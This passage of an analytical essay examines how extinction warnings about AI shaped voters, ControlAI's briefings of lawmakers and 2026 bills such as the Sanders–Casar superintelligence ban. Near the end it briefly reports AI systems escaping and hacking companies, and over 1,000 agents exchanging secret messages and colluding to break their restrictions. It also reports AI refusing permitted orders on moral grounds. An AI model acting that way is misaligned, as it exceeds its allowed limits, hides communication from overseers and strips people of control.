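Pollsters have found plenty of public doubt but little active opposition. In AP-NORC's September poll, only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Some of the 31% who told Politico that development should continue presumably oppose a pause, but they may have felt that way before they heard any warning about extinction.

Showing a backlash requires finding people who became less supportive because of a warning. The Existential Risk Observatory measured support for a pause before and after a warning and found little sign of this. The widening gap between the parties in 2026 is the best candidate for a larger backlash, though Republicans may have been responding to Trump rather than to the warnings.

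Most of the documented opposition therefore comes from politicians, companies and groups with money at stake. If anything, their spending suggests that the industry fears extinction warnings might succeed with voters, not that the warnings have failed. The spending could still create the public hostility that polls have not yet found. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of the voters in a study an attack on a candidate's "doomer" supporters, then asking all of them for their views on the candidate and on a pause.

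## How policymakers respond

Lawmakers can act on a warning in ways that voters can't, but they risk more by repeating one that colleagues find ridiculous. Evidence about how they respond comes from campaigners' accounts of meetings with lawmakers, the public record of what politicians said and proposed, and one large experiment, which did not mention extinction. The public record grew quickly in 2026.

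### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what gets lawmakers to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. There were three kinds of email: one told a story, one offered facts, and a control only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics.

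Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails, and facts raised it by 28%. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. The percentages are relative, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), 67 would have responded to a story and 64 to facts. An aide may have done the clicking, and a click doesn't show that anyone changed their mind or their vote.

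According to Schiff and Schiff's summary of their experiment, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The experiment is a reason to give lawmakers a concrete case as well as a fact sheet, but it didn't test the extinction-risk message or the extinction-by-default narrative.

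Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to engage, perhaps because the subject was new to them. In both parties, emails about ethics drew as much engagement as emails about economics. This suggests that politicians will listen to arguments about more than jobs and growth, at least when listening takes only one click.

### What ControlAI's supporters signed

ControlAI has briefed lawmakers in person about the risk of extinction from AI. Its *2025 Impact report* lists over 200 parliamentarians briefed in little more than a year, a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers, two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Andrea (2026), who testified for ControlAI at those hearings, put the number briefed at 279 by March 2026 and said the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words".

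The MPs and staff who first saw the group's British campaign statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* to sometimes believing them. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement. Other campaigners who avoid the word on similar advice may be wrong to do so.

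But the signatories endorsed much less than the claim that AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped. In their statement, they report that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They praise specialised AI and call superintelligence a danger to national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but they do not ask for a halt. An MP who thought extinction very unlikely could honestly sign the statement, as could one who simply wanted the government to keep its promise.

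The briefings also rely heavily on other people's authority. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because the lawmaker will ask a stranger to prove it. García Martínez recommends handing over the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement instead and letting the lawmaker read the list of signatories. When someone objects that the chief executives who signed it are hyping their products, García Martínez points to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the danger, and to employees who gave up shares worth millions.

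Several parliamentarians doubted that anything would work. One interrupted to ask what to do, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Others asked how governments could manage superintelligence when they couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. García Martínez now mentions practical next steps much earlier in the conversation. Lawmakers who ask what they can do are easier to help than voters who ask, because some actions are open only to lawmakers. In March 2026, for example, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

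### Who agreed to meet

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that 48.5% of the British politicians ControlAI briefed went on to support its statement, excluding those who already supported the campaign or signed without a meeting. García Martínez's first account, a year earlier, gave the rate as one in three. The pitch may have improved, but signing had also become less risky. The first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and after 40 or 50, existing supporters began introducing their colleagues to ControlAI.

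The rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. ControlAI started by contacting every British lawmaker, according to Andrea. lgonza's figures imply a total of about 1,400, counting the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and the group had held a little over 160 meetings. Roughly one in nine therefore heard the briefing. Many of the rest must have been busy, but they would also include anyone who thought the subject absurd. The enthusiasm of those who did meet is hard to judge from their manner, since British parliamentarians seldom tell a visitor that an idea is stupid. Signatures and introductions are better evidence of support than compliments, and García Martínez counts those instead.

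lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and ranked it among the fastest. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, while ControlAI gained 125 in 16 months, or about 94 a year. (Counting from García Martínez's first meetings, in September 2024, would lower that to about 75.) The comparison looks less flattering for MPs alone. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, won over 87 MPs in about a year, and ControlAI had about 46. The People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press, however, and most of the public already agreed with it.

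lgonza and a co-author belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, which they disclose. A bigger problem is that none of the eight campaigns shows how a gentler message about AI would have done with the same politicians. ControlAI could have found out quite cheaply. With about three people to brief 1,400 lawmakers, it had to leave most of them until later anyway, so it could have drawn lots to decide whom to approach first and which version of the pitch to use.

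### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI's British supporters have since received a much stronger request. On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government declined to support the bill.

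The demand for a ban attracted about three quarters as many members of the two Houses of Parliament as the statement on regulation, which 93 had backed in May. Some may have signed the demand because Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news that week. Even so, a call for a halt evidently doesn't deter most of the politicians who will sign a statement about extinction.

Canada offers a rough comparison because ControlAI is campaigning for a prohibition there. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes briefings of over 135 Canadian lawmakers, nearly a third of the total, since July 2025. By late November, more than 40 publicly supported the group's statement. Even if all of them had been briefed, they would make up only about 30% of those briefed, compared with 48.5% in Britain. The stronger demand may have put some people off,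 but the Canadian statement had been public only since June.

### Plain speaking or modest requests

Nate Soares argues that people who work on AI policy hold back much of what they believe when they talk to officials. In his essay for MIRI, he recalls a dinner with an elected official where he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that his worries were much bigger, and included superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", possibly starting within three years.

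The guests had underestimated their listener, though Soares doesn't know how many officials are like this one. He reports that sceptics suspect such officials of telling supporters what they want to hear. When he wrote in 2025, members of Congress had praised the book to him privately, but none would endorse it publicly. An official's private agreement is of limited use to a campaign, which is one argument for ControlAI's practice of asking for a signature.

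Soares also thinks modest bills lead to the wrong argument. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Both were discussing AI as an ordinary industry, and Soares takes this as a sign that nobody had made the danger clear to them.

Vance's later remarks suggest that making the danger clear isn't enough. Shortly after he read *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI getting out of control, an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause AI if that began to happen. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Soares was pleased that Vance had engaged with the real issue. But Vance's doubt was about pausing, and a more vivid account of extinction would not have resolved it.

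One argument for modest requests is that they can pass. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) lists seven AI bills and drafts before Congress in November and judges only Sanders and Casar's ban to be substantially more ambitious than the others. He or she also suggests that Congress might pass a bipartisan safety bill in its next session. Lawmakers also don't need to agree about extinction to support modest bills. A senator who worries about hackers can vote for the same incident reporting rules as one who expects AI to cause extinction.

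Some readers of Soares's essay thought he was giving good advice to the wrong people. One agreed that speakers should not sound ashamed but did not believe that everyone would die. This reader thought it just as respectable to say plainly that the risk is real and society is doing too little about it. Another warned that listeners feel patronised when someone treats a disputed claim as obvious. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners already believe. He and his critics also agreed that it backfires to argue that a disaster deserves attention because it would be enormous, however unlikely it is.

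The two sides disagree about how gravely to describe the danger and how much to ask for, but an advocate can decide these separately. ControlAI describes the danger gravely, but it first asked for regulation, then for a ban as its supporters learned more. García Martínez advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and compromise on the rest. ControlAI also supports a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that is much weaker than a ban. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, the bill would require companies to report certain incidents and would let regulators restrict a dangerous system or shut it down.

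One risk of this approach is that politicians who pass a reporting law will feel they have dealt with the problem. Campaigners would then have used their best opportunity on a measure they consider inadequate. It is too early to know whether this will happen.

### What members of Congress raise themselves

On 16 April 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, began by saying that AI "is not going anywhere", then asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Crane was thus worried about the worst outcome but had already ruled out stopping AI, which is the remedy Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

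Robert Atkinson, who founded the technology think tank ITIF, told the lawmakers that he didn't think AI would kill us, but he still wanted the federal government to pay for serious research on AI safety. Lawmakers who disagree about whether AI will cause extinction could still vote together for that funding.

The article quotes or describes eight members of Congress, and only Crane brought up destruction so directly. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, and others worried about pornographic deepfakes, energy use, or AI that refuses on moral grounds to let soldiers kill. Dave Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" if Congress didn't prepare for AI's effects on his constituents. Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies. The proportions are only a rough guide because a reporter chose which remarks to include,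 but they resemble those in voters' answers to open-ended poll questions.

Many of the lawmakers were also anxious about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company had restricted it to selected customers. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who speaks for the AI Policy Network, an AI safety group, told them that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress neglected national security. His argument was close to the opposite of Soares's. He gave members a reason to act that they already accepted, though the same reason could persuade them to build more powerful AI sooner.

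### What governments proposed in 2026

Officials' language became much more alarmed during the year, but by early December none of the measures in this table that would stop the development of superintelligence had become law.

| Measure | What it would do | Would it halt more powerful AI? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data centre moratorium (March) | Stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards | Only indirectly, because companies could keep using the data centres they have | Not passed |
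| Sanders and Casar's ban (September) | Outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new regulator sets rules | Yes | Not passed |
| Sobel's bill (September) | Outlaw superintelligence in Britain | Yes, in one country | Government opposed |
| California executive order (September) | Speed up a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies | No | Signed |
| Burnham's "Manchester Compact" (November) | Seek international agreement on human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | No | Proposed |

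Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium on data centres as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Yet extinction is a small part of their case. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026) lists ten warning signs, nearly all of them remarks or plans by business leaders. Six are about AI replacing workers, and one is Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe us out. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to ensure that the government approves AI products before their release, that workers share in the profits, and that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change.

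The idea of pausing data centre construction came from environmental campaigners. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 groups, led by Food and Water Watch, had asked Congress for a moratorium the previous December because of electricity bills and the climate. Sanders was the first lawmaker to back them. Someone who believes AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped could welcome the bill, because fewer data centres would probably slow AI down, but the bill is poor evidence that extinction warnings persuaded anyone.

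The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed in September is much closer to what the book recommends, since it would be permanent and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements. Its supporters included Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. The sponsors made a weaker claim, about what superintelligence could do, but still proposed a permanent ban. The bill could also cover more than some of its supporters expect. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, which might include some models now in use.

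Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. On the day Sanders and Casar announced it, two other members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would set voluntary safety standards, according to Common Dreams.

In Britain, Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He promised to chair a new Cabinet committee and to use the G20 presidency to seek the Manchester Compact. Lawmakers had written to him in September asking him to use the presidency to get superintelligence banned. He used some of their language but did not adopt their proposed ban. He also indicated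 that international principles should come before any British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

China's official language also changed. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman responded to an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei by complaining of "fearmongering", according to Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026). In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on LessWrong. The essay has no legal force. That month, China's planning agency promised to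 speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, measures that would regulate AI rather than halt it.

The White House responded least to the warnings. Cappelletti reports that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight, even from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and had told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence". In November, Amodei proposed outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture". American and Chinese officials were expected to discuss AI safety when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, but such talks fall far short of a treaty to stop AI development.

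### What else could explain the shift

Incidents involving AI are the strongest rival explanation for policymakers' actions. Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September, before Coxon's resignation, so the insiders' warnings that month can't have prompted it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, instead cites AI systems that had escaped and hacked other companies, including over 1,000 OpenAI agents that had exchanged secret messages and worked together to break their restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and called the company's test "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

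Warnings also seem to have had some effect. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules after an Anthropic researcher spoke publicly about AI escaping human control. The warning and the incidents probably reinforced each other, since people can more easily believe that AI might escape once some AI systems have done so. However, this warning was weaker than the claim that AI will cause extinction unless it is stopped, and the lawmakers asked for rules rather than a halt.

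Company leaders' own calls for a slowdown also made it harder to portray politicians who repeat them as enemies of technology. The moratorium bill quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, saying that they would support slowing down if others did too. But company leaders also have interests in how governments regulate them, as Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) notes. Politicians who follow their lead are likely to end up with testing and oversight instead of a ban.

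Lawmakers may also have been responding to voters, who care more about jobs and electricity bills than about extinction. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2021. When the public talked more about AI, Congress tended to talk more about it afterwards. When Schiff separated the messages by theme, this pattern held only for AI's economic effects, and not for ethics.

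If the same is true now, public fear about jobs will reach Congress more readily than public fear of extinction, and the reasons given for the data centre moratorium fit that pattern. But the study is only suggestive, because some other event could have caught the public's attention first and Congress's a little later. Nor was extinction or superintelligence one of the three main themes, which were economics, geopolitics and ethics. In Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, ethics did as well as economics, which also suggests that lawmakers will look at other subjects when someone raises them directly.

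National security concerns can lead lawmakers to support or oppose a slowdown. ControlAI calls superintelligence a security threat in its statement, which gives cautious politicians a respectable reason to sign. Opponents of a slowdown also cite security, arguing that China would pull ahead. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union, but that argument persuades only people who think China would keep such an agreement.

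These explanations are least convincing for the early growth of ControlAI's British coalition. It had passed 100 supporters by February 2026, before that summer's escapes and Amodei's September proposal for a slowdown, which Altman and Musk endorsed. García Martínez attributes some of the interest to sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. It is easier to see how deepfakes could persuade an MP to take a meeting about AI than to sign a statement about extinction.
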